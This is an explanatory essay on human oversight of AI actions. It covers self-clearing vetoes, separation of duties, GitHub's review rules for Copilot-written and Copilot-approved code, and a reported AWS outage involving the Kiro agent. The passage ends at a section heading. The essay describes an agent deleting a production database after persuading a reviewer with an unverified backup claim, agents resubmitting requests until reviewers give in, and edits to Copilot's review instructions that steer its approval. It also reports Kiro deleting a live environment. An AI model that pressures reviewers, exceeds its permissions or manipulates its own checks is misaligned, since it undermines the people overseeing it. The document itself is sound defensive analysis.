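# Self-Clearing Vetoes in Human Oversight of AI

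## What makes a veto self-clearing

Many organisations that use AI systems let a person or a second AI model stop an action before it takes effect. For example, a programmer can reject a software change that an AI system has written, and an AI developer can hold back a new model that did badly in a safety test. Each of these decisions is a *veto*, which blocks one specific action until someone lifts it. A veto's value depends partly on who can place it and who can lift it. A veto is *self-clearing* if the party that placed it can lift it alone.

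Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, is tidying a company's cloud account. It asks for permission to delete a production database, meaning one that the company's live service depends on. A human reviewer blocks the request. The agent answers that a backup exists and that the old database costs money every day. Ten minutes later the same reviewer lifts the block, and the agent deletes the database without a second person having looked at either decision.

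The agent here is the *proposer*, the person or AI system that wants the action to happen. The reviewer is the *raiser*, the party that places the veto, and ten minutes later also becomes the *clearer*, the party with the power to lift it. Somebody else, perhaps a security team, is the *rule-setter*, who decided that deletions in production need a review and can change that decision. The rule-setter is easy to forget because they can remove the block without touching the request. A raiser doesn't have to be human. An automatic rule might block the deletion of every database labeled "production", and then anyone who can edit the label has a clearer's power.

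Regulators who worry about automated decisions often require or encourage a "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use the phrase for an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, and they cite a count of over forty US government policies that require some sort of human oversight or involvement. They adopt that definition because regulators think in those terms, and then criticise it. They argue that people and machines working together create problems of their own, so merely adding a person fixes nothing and regulators should regulate the whole arrangement. That arrangement includes the power to lift a block, and the reviewer in the example was in the loop throughout.

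### Three ways for one party to undo a veto

The reviewer in the example reversed their own decision. That is self-clearing in the narrow sense, and the objection disappears along with the block.

Sometimes the blocked party, rather than the reviewer, lifts the veto. The agent might run under an account with administrator rights that let it switch off the approval step, or the engineer who gave the agent its task might be able to click past the block. In both cases, the reviewer still objects, but the objection has no effect.

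An *override* is a decision to go ahead despite a veto. Overrides have legitimate uses, such as during an overnight outage when the reviewer is asleep. They become a problem when the person who writes the override also approves it. For example, an on-call manager who neither proposed nor vetoed a deletion might fill in an exception form, cite an emergency, and sign the same form as approver.

In all of these cases, the veto is self-clearing if a single independent party can take the action from blocked to done. Such a veto holds only as long as that party wants it to. A party is *independent* if the other parties to the decision do not control its judgement, account or permissions.

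The test starts at the block rather than at the proposal. The agent had supported the deletion from the beginning, so once the block was in place, only the reviewer's judgement stood between the database and its deletion, exactly as before the block. Counting from the proposal would include both the agent and the reviewer. The company could truthfully report that no deletion goes through without both, but this would make the oversight look stronger than it is.

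One reviewer's approval would have been enough to allow the deletion at the start, but lifting a block should take more people because the block is evidence that the request may be harmful. A competent reviewer blocks harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so harmful requests make up a larger share of blocked requests than of all requests. An organisation that can assign a second reviewer to only some requests should probably choose the blocked ones.

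### When lifting one's own veto does no harm

Self-clearing is often just good reviewing. Suppose the reviewer blocked the deletion because the request named no backup. An engineer then restores a backup on a spare machine, and the reviewer confirms that the restored tables match the live ones. The objection was specific, and new evidence answered it. The person who raised it is probably best placed to see that. Involving a second person would take time and add little, though they might notice another reason to refuse that the reviewer overlooked.

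The same click can come about in other ways. The reviewer may have mistaken the production database for a test copy with a similar name. The reviewer may be under pressure from a manager with a deadline, or tired of an agent that resubmits the request after every refusal. A fluent explanation may persuade the reviewer without adding any verified facts, as in the opening example, where the agent said that a backup existed and nobody checked. Or the reviewer may not be involved at all, because someone else controls the reviewer's account.

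The approval system records all of these cases the same way, as the authorised reviewer lifting the block. A policy that lets raisers lift their own vetoes "once new evidence answers the objection" therefore relies on the raiser to judge the evidence, when the raiser's judgement is what is in doubt. The source of the evidence also matters. If the only proof of a backup is a message from the agent, the agent has in effect supplied both the request and the grounds for clearing it. A restore that the reviewer ran personally is much stronger evidence.

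A self-clearing veto still forces a pause, and Crootof and colleagues list friction among the roles that a human can play in an automated process. Ten minutes may be long enough for a reviewer to notice a wrong name. That could be all the protection the company needs against a careless request, but it would not stop a thief who has the reviewer's password.

### Two keys and separate duties

The rule behind the single-party test is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder include *separation of privilege* among eight design principles for systems that several people share. The principle is that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs only one. They credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Once the lock is shut, its owner can keep the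 keys in different places and put a different program, organisation or person in charge of each, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the lock. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people give the correct command.

A reviewer's bad reasons for lifting a block can generally be classed as accident, deception or breach of trust. The reviewer might misread a name or believe a false claim about a backup, or someone might misuse the reviewer's account. When one click both withdraws the reviewer's objection and releases the deletion, a single failure of this kind is enough, whereas if two people had to approve separately, it would have to happen twice.

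Saltzer and Schroeder also give a way to look for hidden clearers. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on up. The same method works for a veto. A reviewer who has no button for lifting blocks may still be able to edit the rule that says who gets the button, or appoint the person who edits that rule. Under what Saltzer and Schroeder call hierarchical control, each authorisation is controlled by another above it, so the whole forms a tree. Whoever controls the top of the tree can lift any veto lower down.

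Another of the eight principles is that a system should check every access for authority. Designers should be wary of reusing earlier results to save time, because the authority may have changed since. Approvals can become outdated in a similar way. *Binding* means tying an approval to one exact action or version so that it can't be used for another. Without binding, a reviewer might approve the deletion of one database on Monday, and the agent might use that approval on Tuesday to get past the veto on deleting a different database, which nobody had lifted.

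In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that data integrity is the first concern for the computing that runs a business and controls its assets. They observed that most discussions of computer security concentrated on preventing disclosure, and that the US Department of Defense had written its criteria around classified information. Their policy drew on commercial practice, and it is the usual reference for *separation of duties*, the rule that no single party may perform all the steps of a sensitive operation. For example, a clerk who orders goods, confirms that they arrived and pays the supplier can pay a supplier that does not exist. If different people do these three tasks, the clerk needs an accomplice to commit the fraud.

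Separate duties and double keys are close relatives, though they ask for different things. A two-key lock needs two people to agree on the same decision. Separation of duties gives different steps to different people, who may never discuss the matter at all. Applied to a veto, it treats objecting, lifting the objection and carrying out the action as steps of one operation and keeps them out of one pair of hands. (Some versions of the rule also look at what a person has already done in the same transaction before settling what that person may do next.)

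The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under this control, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then sets access permissions to match. The stated aim is to reduce the risk that someone could act maliciously without collusion, so two people who conspire can still succeed. NIST adds that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions, and that organisations should look across all their systems, since a violation can span several. The check across systems is easy to neglect, and a reviewer who cannot lift a block in the approval tool might still have full administrator rights on the database itself.

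AC-5 leaves each organisation to list the duties that must be separated. A company that doesn't list "placing a block" and "lifting a block" could meet the wording of the control and keep every one of its vetoes self-clearing. The catalogue also has a more specific optional enhancement, dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a chosen command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating these people to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

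A further enhancement does the opposite, providing for an audited override of automated access controls by roles and under conditions that the organisation defines in advance, such as a threat to human life. Its wording does not require a second person. By design, one engineer on duty can unblock an action and carry it out, and the organisation relies on the audit record to show afterwards whether the emergency was real. Saltzer and Schroeder might not have disapproved. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but the designers may then find that they have accounted for the trouble or that it is unimportant.

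How this applies to AI agents is less settled. AC-5 concerns the duties of individuals, and an agent often works through an individual's account. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, with separate guidance planned for single agents and for systems of several agents. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing.) As of October 20, 2026, the work was still under way, and the available drafts were a concept paper and an annotated outline on predictive AI. For now, each company has to decide whether an agent and the engineer whose account it uses are two parties or one.

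### Counting parties by who controls them

Two names on an approval form do not always mean two parties. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a careful way to count the parties. The source calls for some caution because it is a preprint without peer review, all three authors work for a Chinese security company, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, and one of the paper's main applications is the company's protocol. However, the definitions do not depend on the product, and readers can try them out on paper.

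Their unit is the *trust domain*, a boundary within which the analyst treats compromise, administration, software updates, ownership of keys or organisational control as shared. Let *X* be a group of trust domains and *a* one concrete action. *X* has execution authority over *a*, written EA(*X*, *a*), when *X* can cause the action without an indispensable decision from anyone outside *X*. The group is *minimal* when EA(*X*, *a*) holds and fails for every smaller group inside it. A system may have several minimal groups. Authority here need not be legitimate, so a thief who controls an administrator's account has it too.

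A veto fails the single-party test if, from the moment of the block, any minimal group has just one member. Suppose the company in the example changes its rule so that two reviewers must agree before anyone lifts a veto on a deletion. The pair of reviewers is now a minimal group. But if an IT administrator can reset both reviewers' passwords and log in as each of them, the administrator alone is another minimal group. The veto then fails the test, even though the approval screen will show two names.

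According to Wu and colleagues, a second component is not a second party, and adds no separation, if the first party can alter its rule, manufacture all the inputs it accepts, disable it, or route around it. An AI model that serves as the second reviewer can fail in each of these ways. If the engineers who want the deletion also write the model's instructions, they can alter its rule. If the model sees only what the agent chooses to send, the agent manufactures its inputs. The first party can also disable the model if it controls the off switch, or route around it if another tool can delete databases without the model's approval.

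A veto blocks only the path it governs. An agent that cannot run the "delete database" command might still erase the disk that holds the database, or start a maintenance script that does the same job. Wu and colleagues say that a veto prevents an action outright only if it covers every feasible route to that action. They also treat a negative verdict, however sternly worded, as advice rather than a veto if it cannot itself stop the governed path.

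Repair and recovery procedures can also change how many trust domains must contribute to an action. In a preprint's model of the Havenlon protocol, the ordinary route to the protected action needs contributions from five domains. Replacing a certificate, the digital credential by which one component recognises another, opens a known route that needs only three. The Linux computer in the design still cannot complete the action by itself, but the requirement falls without anyone having to persuade an approver. The preprint leaves open whether the deployed system has other bypasses. Any such analysis has this limit, because an analyst can count only the routes they have found. A count of domains also cannot rule out collusion between them.

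The number of separate trust domains also depends on the threat. Two employees of the same company are separate trust domains if the worry is a careless or dishonest employee. If the worry is that the company itself wants the action too much, they may count as one, because both answer to the same management. Wu and colleagues offer a method for exposing power held by one party, so that someone can compare it with the consequences of the action. They do not claim that such power is always wrong.

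Separate control is still not quite enough, because two separately controlled parties can make the same mistake. Two AI reviewers from different firms might use the same underlying model, and a request that fools one would then tend to fool the other. NIST makes a similar point in its control on redundant content filters, which defines independence as a different code base, different supporting libraries, and multiple independent system processes. For human reviewers, the nearest equivalent is probably having the second person look at the evidence before hearing what the first one thinks.

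### What a second party changes, in invented numbers

The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the parts of the problem multiply.

Suppose a reviewer blocks 90% of harmful requests and later, acting alone, wrongly lifts 40% of those blocks. The lifted blocks let through 36% of all harmful requests, in addition to the 10% the reviewer never blocked. In total, 46% pass and the reviewer stops only 54%.

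If an independent clearer, who wrongly lifts 20% of the blocks, has the power to lift instead, the total becomes 10% plus 18%, or 28%. If the reviewer and the clearer must both agree, and their errors are independent, they both wrongly lift 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the blocks. That adds 7.2% to the original 10%, for a total of 17.2%. If the clearer merely copies the reviewer, the total is 46% again, because together they lift exactly what the reviewer would have lifted alone.

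Requiring two people to agree before lifting a block leaves more legitimate requests blocked. Suppose the reviewer wrongly blocks 20% of legitimate requests, and each person who reconsiders a wrongful block lifts it 90% of the time. With one person reconsidering, 10% of the wrongly blocked requests stay blocked, which is 2% of all legitimate requests. With two who must agree, both lift the block 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so 19% stay blocked, or 3.8% of all legitimate requests.

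| Who must agree to lift the veto (invented numbers) | Harmful requests that pass | Legitimate requests that stay stuck |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer alone | 46% | 2% |
| An independent clearer alone | 28% | 2% |
| Both, erring independently | 17.2% | 3.8% |
| Both, but the second copies the first | 46% | 2% |

The drop from 46% to 28% comes entirely from the assumption that the outsider errs half as often as the reviewer. That may be realistic if the reviewer's errors came from a deadline or an insistent agent that the outsider never faced. But if the outsider also errs 40% of the time, the figure stays at 46%, however independent the outsider is. Requiring both to agree before a block is lifted depends less on this assumption. If each wrongly lifts 40% of the blocks, independently, they let through 10% plus 14.4%, or 24.4%.

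Partial overlap in their errors reduces the gain. Suppose that, in the earlier pair with error rates of 40% and 20%, every request that fools the clearer also fools the reviewer. Both are then wrong on 20% of the blocks instead of 8%, and 28% of harmful requests pass, the same as if the clearer decided alone. That 28% includes the 10% that nobody blocked, which no rule about lifting blocks can reduce.

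A single clearer looks worse when an agent can resubmit a request with almost no effort. If the reviewer decides afresh each time, with a 40% chance of wrongly lifting the block, the block survives three attempts only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, and about 81% of harmful requests pass. With two independent clearers, about 30% pass after three attempts. The 81% is only an illustration, because real reviewers do not decide afresh each time. Some become stricter by the third request and others give in.

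Whether the extra stuck requests are justified depends on how rare and how serious the harm is. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. If the reviewer lifts vetoes alone, between four and five harmful requests pass and about 20 legitimate ones stay stuck. With two independent clearers, fewer than two harmful requests pass and about 38 legitimate ones stay stuck. Using two clearers therefore blocks roughly six more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would have destroyed a production database, but not if it would have misnamed a folder.

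The extra scrutiny should come when a block is lifted, because a blocked request in the same 1,000 is about 34 times as likely to be harmful as an unblocked one. The reviewer blocks 207 requests, of which 9 (about 4%) are harmful and 198 are legitimate. Of the 793 requests the reviewer lets through at once, one is harmful.

The second clearer sees only the requests that the first reviewer already wants to release. There are about 182 of these, and fewer than four are harmful, so someone who approved every one would be right 98% of the time. If the second clearer notices this and starts approving requests without examining them, the second review no longer catches anything, and the share of harmful requests that pass returns to 46%.

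## Code review on GitHub when AI writes and reviews the code

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Many companies use it to ensure that a second person looks at a change before it enters their software. GitHub is a good place to look for self-clearing vetoes because it publishes its rules for who may block a change and who may lift the block. It had to extend those rules when AI systems began to write code on the site, and changed them again when it let an AI system approve code.

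### From draft to merge

A project's code is kept in a *repository*, and the official version is usually a *branch* called "main". A programmer who wants to change it works on a separate branch, saves the work in units called *commits*, and *pushes* (uploads) them to GitHub. The programmer then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge that branch into main. It may start as a draft and become open for review later. Reviewers comment, the author pushes corrections, and someone merges the pull request or closes it unmerged.

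GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines three review decisions. A reviewer chooses "Comment" to leave feedback without taking a position, "Approve" to signal that the change is ready to merge, or "Request changes" to flag something the author should address first. Anyone who can read the repository can submit a review, but only approvals from people with *write access*, the permission to change the repository's code, count towards a required number.

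A request for changes is not automatically a veto. In *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, GitHub calls it "purely informational" unless the repository has a rule that requires pull requests on the branch in question. Administrators can set that rule in a *ruleset*, the method GitHub recommends, or in a *branch protection rule*, an alternative with many of the same options. Once the rule is on, a request for changes from anyone with write access or higher blocks the merge until the same person approves. (GitHub's *About protected branches* mentions this effect only for objections from people with administrator permissions, so the documentation is inconsistent about whose objection blocks a merge.)

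### Who can lift a request for changes

On GitHub, the reviewer who requested changes normally lifts the block by submitting a new review that approves the pull request. That review also counts as an approval, and it may be the only one the branch requires. This works well when the author has fixed the fault and the reviewer has checked the fix. But GitHub does not require the code to have changed, so a reviewer who simply gives in can lift the block the same way.

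The other way to lift the block is to *dismiss* the review, which turns it into an ordinary comment. GitHub introduced this in *Dismissing reviews on Pull Requests* (2016) to unblock pull requests. Whoever dismisses a review must give a reason, which GitHub hoped would keep people from bypassing reviews out of convenience. Colleagues can read the reason in the pull request's conversation, but nobody has to accept it before the merge.

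GitHub's *Dismissing a pull request review* offers dismissal for cases where the pull request has changed and the reviewer is unavailable to look again. Anyone with write access can then dismiss the review. GitHub mentions no check that the reviewer is unavailable, and no rule that stops the author of the pull request from dismissing the review. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that publishes security advice, describes the power to dismiss reviews without any condition about the reviewer's availability. Its *review_dismissal_allowed* recommends restricting this power to a limited number of users because important comments may otherwise be forgotten, though it rates the problem as low in severity.

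Suppose Ana opens a pull request on a branch that requires one approval, and Chloe approves it. Ben then finds a security hole and requests changes. All three have write access, and nobody pushes new code. Ana can dismiss Ben's review and merge, because Chloe's earlier approval still satisfies the rule. Ben can also remove the block on his own by approving. Chloe's approval doesn't serve as a check here because she gave it before anyone had mentioned the security hole.

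Stricter settings can stop Ana, but they don't change Ben's position. In the table, neither of them is an administrator or a member of the security team.

| Rules on the branch | Can Ana merge alone after Ben's objection? | Can Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| One approval required | Yes, by dismissing Ben's review | Yes, by approving |
| One approval required, and only the security team may dismiss reviews | No | Yes, by approving |
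| Two approvals required | No, because only Chloe's approval remains | Yes, because his approval is the second |

Administrators can limit who may dismiss a review to chosen people, teams or apps. This restriction is available in branch protection rules, and GitHub extended it to repository rulesets in July 2026 (*Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets*, 2026).

No rule in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* requires Ben to find a second person before he withdraws his own objection. A company could probably add this requirement as a *status check*, a pass-or-fail result that another program reports to GitHub. After every request for changes, the program would report a failure until someone other than the objector had looked at the code. The company would have to name that program as the only accepted source, because otherwise any person or program with write access can set the state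 of any status check. The same loophole affects automatic vetoes. If a required test fails and the company has not named an accepted source for the result, a programmer with write access could report a pass.

### Closing the routes around a reviewer

Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, but this rule alone is easy to get around. Ben could push a few commits to Ana's branch and then approve the result. His approval counts because Ana opened the pull request, even though some of the code is his. An optional setting prevents this by requiring an approval from someone other than the last person to push.

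Ana could also wait for Chloe's approval and then push changes that Chloe never saw, which GitHub calls hijacking a pull request. To prevent this, administrators can make approvals lapse when new code arrives. GitHub records the exact set of changes when Chloe approves and dismisses her approval if that set later differs. This binds her approval to the version she read. The last-push setting is a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers. It leaves older approvals in place and requires only that someone other than the last person to push has approved. GitHub advises companies that worry about hijacking to make stale approvals lapse instead.

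An approval can also go stale when nobody touches the author's branch. The *merge base* is the most recent commit that the author's branch shares with the target branch, and if it moves, the merge may include changes that the reviewer did not see. Since GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), such a move also cancels approvals on branches set to dismiss stale approvals, though approvals usually survive if it introduces no new changes. The same update stopped GitHub from combining approvals from separate pull requests, a practice that had let people merge into a protected branch without an approved pull request.

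Another rule prevents Ana from merging a second pull request for the same commit while Ben's objection stands on the first. As worded, this covers only open pull requests that point to an identical commit. The rule would probably no longer apply if Ana closed the first pull request or changed a single line of the code. She would still need whatever approvals the branch requires, but they could come from someone who doesn't know about Ben's objection.

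Companies can also decide whose approval counts for which files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a company requiring two reviews from its security team for changes to authentication files. A ruleset can name up to 15 teams and require up to ten approvals from each. If Ben's security hole is in one of the authentication files, Chloe's approval doesn't count toward the requirement unless she is on the security team.

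Administrators are the largest exception. By default, branch protection rules do not apply to them, so an administrator could merge Ana's pull request without dismissing Ben's review. The option "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" extends the rules to administrators. Rulesets instead have a list of the roles, teams and apps that may bypass them.

Anyone with administrator access to a repository can edit or delete its rulesets, even if they are not on that list, so they could switch a rule off, merge, and switch it on again. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who can change the list of people with access applies here almost unchanged.

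### When Copilot writes the code

Copilot is GitHub's family of AI tools for programmers. One of these tools, the Copilot cloud agent (formerly the coding agent), takes a written task such as a bug report, works on its own branch and opens a draft pull request. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the resulting commits and the developer who requested the work as co-author. Read literally, the author rule would let that developer approve the pull request, because Copilot wrote the code. One person could then request, approve and merge a change, while the record would list both Copilot and the developer.

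GitHub had closed this gap by July 2025, while the agent was still in preview. According to that month's version of *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, developers who had assigned a task to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request if the repository required approvals. By May 2026, they could approve it, but GitHub did not count their approval towards the required number. The September 2026 version, *Review output from Copilot*, keeps this rule and adds that "another reviewer" must approve before the merge.

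In June and July 2026, other parts of GitHub's documentation still used the older wording, under which the requester could not approve at all. The difference matters little in practice, since the requester needs somebody else's approval under either wording.

GitHub's rule treats whoever asks for code as its author, even if that person wrote none of it. This seems right, because the requester chose the task and wants the result. NIST's separation-of-duties control doesn't specify whether an agent and the engineer directing it are two parties, but GitHub counts them as one for approvals.

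The same reasoning applies to *automations*, which start the cloud agent on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve it.

GitHub's wording applies the requester rule to pull requests that someone asked Copilot to create, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a reviewer who has Copilot change a colleague's pull request. For example, Ben could mention Copilot in a comment on Ana's pull request and tell it to rewrite part of her code. He would then have shaped the code he is about to approve, though Copilot pushed it. The rule also has no effect on a branch that requires no approvals, where the requester can merge Copilot's work alone. It does not cover an agent that works with an engineer's own account and permissions, whose code looks like the engineer's.

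The requester can lift one other hold alone. *Workflows* are scripts that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test code, and they may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they do not run on Copilot's code until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub directs the requester to this button and warns them to inspect the changes first, especially changes to the workflow files. With *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub let administrators remove this step because it slows down testing.

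### When Copilot approves the code

GitHub dealt with automated approvals before Copilot gave any. Its workflow service, GitHub Actions, could approve pull requests, so a user could have a workflow approve a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub (2022) gave organisations a setting to block these approvals, but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

In August 2025, Copilot code review always left a "Comment" review and never an approval, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*. Two changes in August and September 2026 gave the tool a larger role.

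GitHub extended its AI reviewer's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including the cloud agent, whose pull requests had previously received only a limited version of these reviews. GitHub also removed a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines, so the reviewer can now examine very large changes.

The other change, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, lets Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number of approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. An enterprise can forbid it or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to the administrators of each repository. Those administrators can limit which file paths Copilot may approve. Copilot's approval lapses when someone pushes new commits.

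GitHub states that Copilot's approval satisfies the rule in the same way as a teammate's. Suppose Copilot, rather than Chloe, had approved Ana's pull request. Ana can then dismiss Ben's objection and merge. She is the only human who has agreed to the change, and the only other human who looked at it objected. A company should probably restrict review dismissals before it turns on Copilot approvals.

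GitHub says that Copilot leaves a "Comment" review by default and that administrators can configure it to leave "Approve" reviews too, but describes no option that lets it request changes. Copilot's comment about a serious flaw is therefore only advice, unless the repository requires people to resolve every comment before a merge. Even then, a person can mark the comment as resolved and give "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason. Copilot does not see written replies to its comments, although it may raise the same point again in a later review.

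It is unclear from GitHub's documentation whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot wrote the code. It might, because the description of Copilot approvals contains no exception for such code, and the reviewer now fully reviews the cloud agent's pull requests. But authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and GitHub stated in June 2026 that the cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request and that a human must review and merge its work. That statement, however, predates Copilot approvals and concerns the agent that writes code, whereas the reviewer is a separate tool with its own account name. A company that plans to turn on Copilot approvals could find out by trying them in a test repository.

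If the approval does count there, the requester rule loses most of its effect. A developer could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it, and merge it without involving a colleague. This would literally satisfy the requirement for "another reviewer", but not its purpose of involving someone other than the person who wanted the change.

### Whether Copilot is a second party

A separate account does not make Copilot's reviewer independent. One criterion in Wu and colleagues' test is whether the first party can alter the second party's rule. Companies can write instructions for Copilot's reviews in files stored with the code. Copilot reads those files from the branch under review, not the main branch, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. Ana can therefore change the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that she wants it to approve. For instance,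 she could add a line describing her unusual login code as an intentional pattern.

Anyone who read the pull request would see the new line among the changed files. But if Copilot is the only reviewer, a person may never read it. Administrators can probably prevent this by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve.

Copilot does not review log files, one type of image file, or dependency files such as `package.json`, which lists the outside software a JavaScript project uses. An attacker who wanted to bring malicious software into a product might well start with that list. A company that counts Copilot's approvals can cover the gap by using the required-reviewer rule to make a human team approve any change to the files Copilot skips.

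It is harder to tell whether the reviewer's judgement is independent of the writer's. A model might favour code that resembles what it would have written. It might also miss the same faults as the writer, because both learned from similar material. Using different models could reduce both risks, but a company cannot make sure that the reviewer runs on a different model from the writer. Customers can sometimes choose the model that the cloud agent uses, but GitHub selects the mix of models behind the reviewer and does not support switching, on the grounds that a change would probably make the reviews less reliable.

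Shared blind spots do more harm because of the order in which the tools run. By default, Copilot code review checks the cloud agent's work before the agent finishes, and the agent tries to fix whatever the review finds. When Copilot later reviews the finished pull request, many of the remaining mistakes will be ones it has already missed once.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cloud agent makes 100 mistakes and the first review catches 70, which the agent repairs. If the second review were equally good and independent of the first, it would catch 21 of the remaining 30 and leave nine. If it missed the same mistakes as the first, all 30 would remain. A human who catches only half of all mistakes, but whose misses are unrelated to Copilot's, would leave 15. The human is a weaker reviewer in general but would be more useful than a Copilot review that repeated its earlier misses. Copilot's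 actual second review would probably leave between nine and 30 mistakes, because language models do not give the same answer every time.

A company could measure this by planting known faults of similar difficulty in code from Copilot, from another developer's model and from its own programmers, then comparing how many the reviewer catches in each. A lower catch rate on Copilot's code would be a warning sign, though the cause could be either favouritism or a shared blind spot.

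The company could check for shared blind spots by having two reviewers examine the same faults separately. If each misses 30% and their errors are independent, about 9% of the faults should get past both. If 25% get past both, the second reviewer catches only five of every 30 faults the first one missed, or about one in six. The second reviewer's overall catch rate is 70% in either case, so the company couldn't detect the overlap from that rate alone.

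GitHub's overview of Copilot code review reports no results of this kind, but it warns that Copilot may miss problems and make mistakes, and it tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review. That advice does not fit well with a setting that lets Copilot's approval replace a teammate's. Human review does not guarantee that problems are caught either, since people also approve changes without looking closely.

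In November 2026, GitHub announced a rebuilt version of the reviewer. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) says it combines independent AI reviewers to catch more bugs with fewer false alarms. This is GitHub's account of its own product, and "independent" could mean anything from separate runs of one model to models from different developers. The word also describes only how the reviewers relate to one another, so they could still share a blind spot with the agent that wrote the code.

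## The Amazon outage and the missing second approval

GitHub's review rules apply to code before it is merged into a project. An AI agent with access to a live system can change that system directly, so there may be no pull request for a colleague to block. The Financial Times reported that such an agent brought down a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in December 2025, and that the engineers who used it had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon blames the outage on user error.

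### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, sells to programmers and uses in its own operations. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage involving Kiro, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other resources that a service runs on. A 13-hour interruption followed.

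The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper there had been at least two such outages in recent months. The employee called them small but "entirely foreseeable", and said engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention.

### Amazon's reply

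Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20, 2026, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. The misconfiguration was in a *role*, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change.

The company called the event "extremely limited". It affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions, but not computing, storage, database or AI services, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon said it had nevertheless added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, because it insists on learning from experience.

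A spokesperson told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. The spokesperson said the engineer involved was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and described this as a problem of user access control rather than AI autonomy.

Amazon's rebuttal leaves much of the newspaper's account undisputed. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, so the 13-hour figure rests on the newspaper's sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon's statement also did not deny that the engineers could act without a second approval.

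Amazon did dispute that the second incident had affected AWS. Employees had told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In the rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

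### An agent with its operator's permissions

The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers in both incidents could make changes without a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

A rule that requires a second approval works as a standing veto, because every change to production is blocked until a colleague clears it. In December, this veto apparently did not apply to the engineer, so it did not apply to Kiro either. Amazon's explanation fits this account, because an overly broad role may have let the changes go ahead without a colleague's approval. On either version, one engineer's authority was enough to take down a live service, so whether to blame the engineer or the AI matters less here than it did for Amazon's public image.

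Inherited permissions are a problem in their own right. When a company gives an engineer broad access, it relies partly on the engineer's caution. An engineer may hold the right to delete a production environment for years and never consider using it. An agent with the same right, told to fix a fault, may treat deletion as one more way to finish the job. Amazon is correct that a person could have made the same change by hand, but that person would first have had to decide to delete the environment. With Kiro, the engineer only had to set a goal and let the agent choose the means. (Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.)

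The alternative is to give the agent its own permissions, narrower than the engineer's, as one team at Amazon has done. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the team's agent, which is built on Kiro and investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro. It has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it cannot delete anything in them. In one case, it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the engineer on call then decided what to do.

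Somarouthu, a developer on that team, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. Read-only access is therefore a small limitation for the team, but it would prevent an agent meant to carry out repairs from doing its job. Read-only access also doesn't add a second approval, because an engineer with a broad enough role could still delete an environment alone if the agent recommended it.

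### Why the engineer's own click is not a second approval

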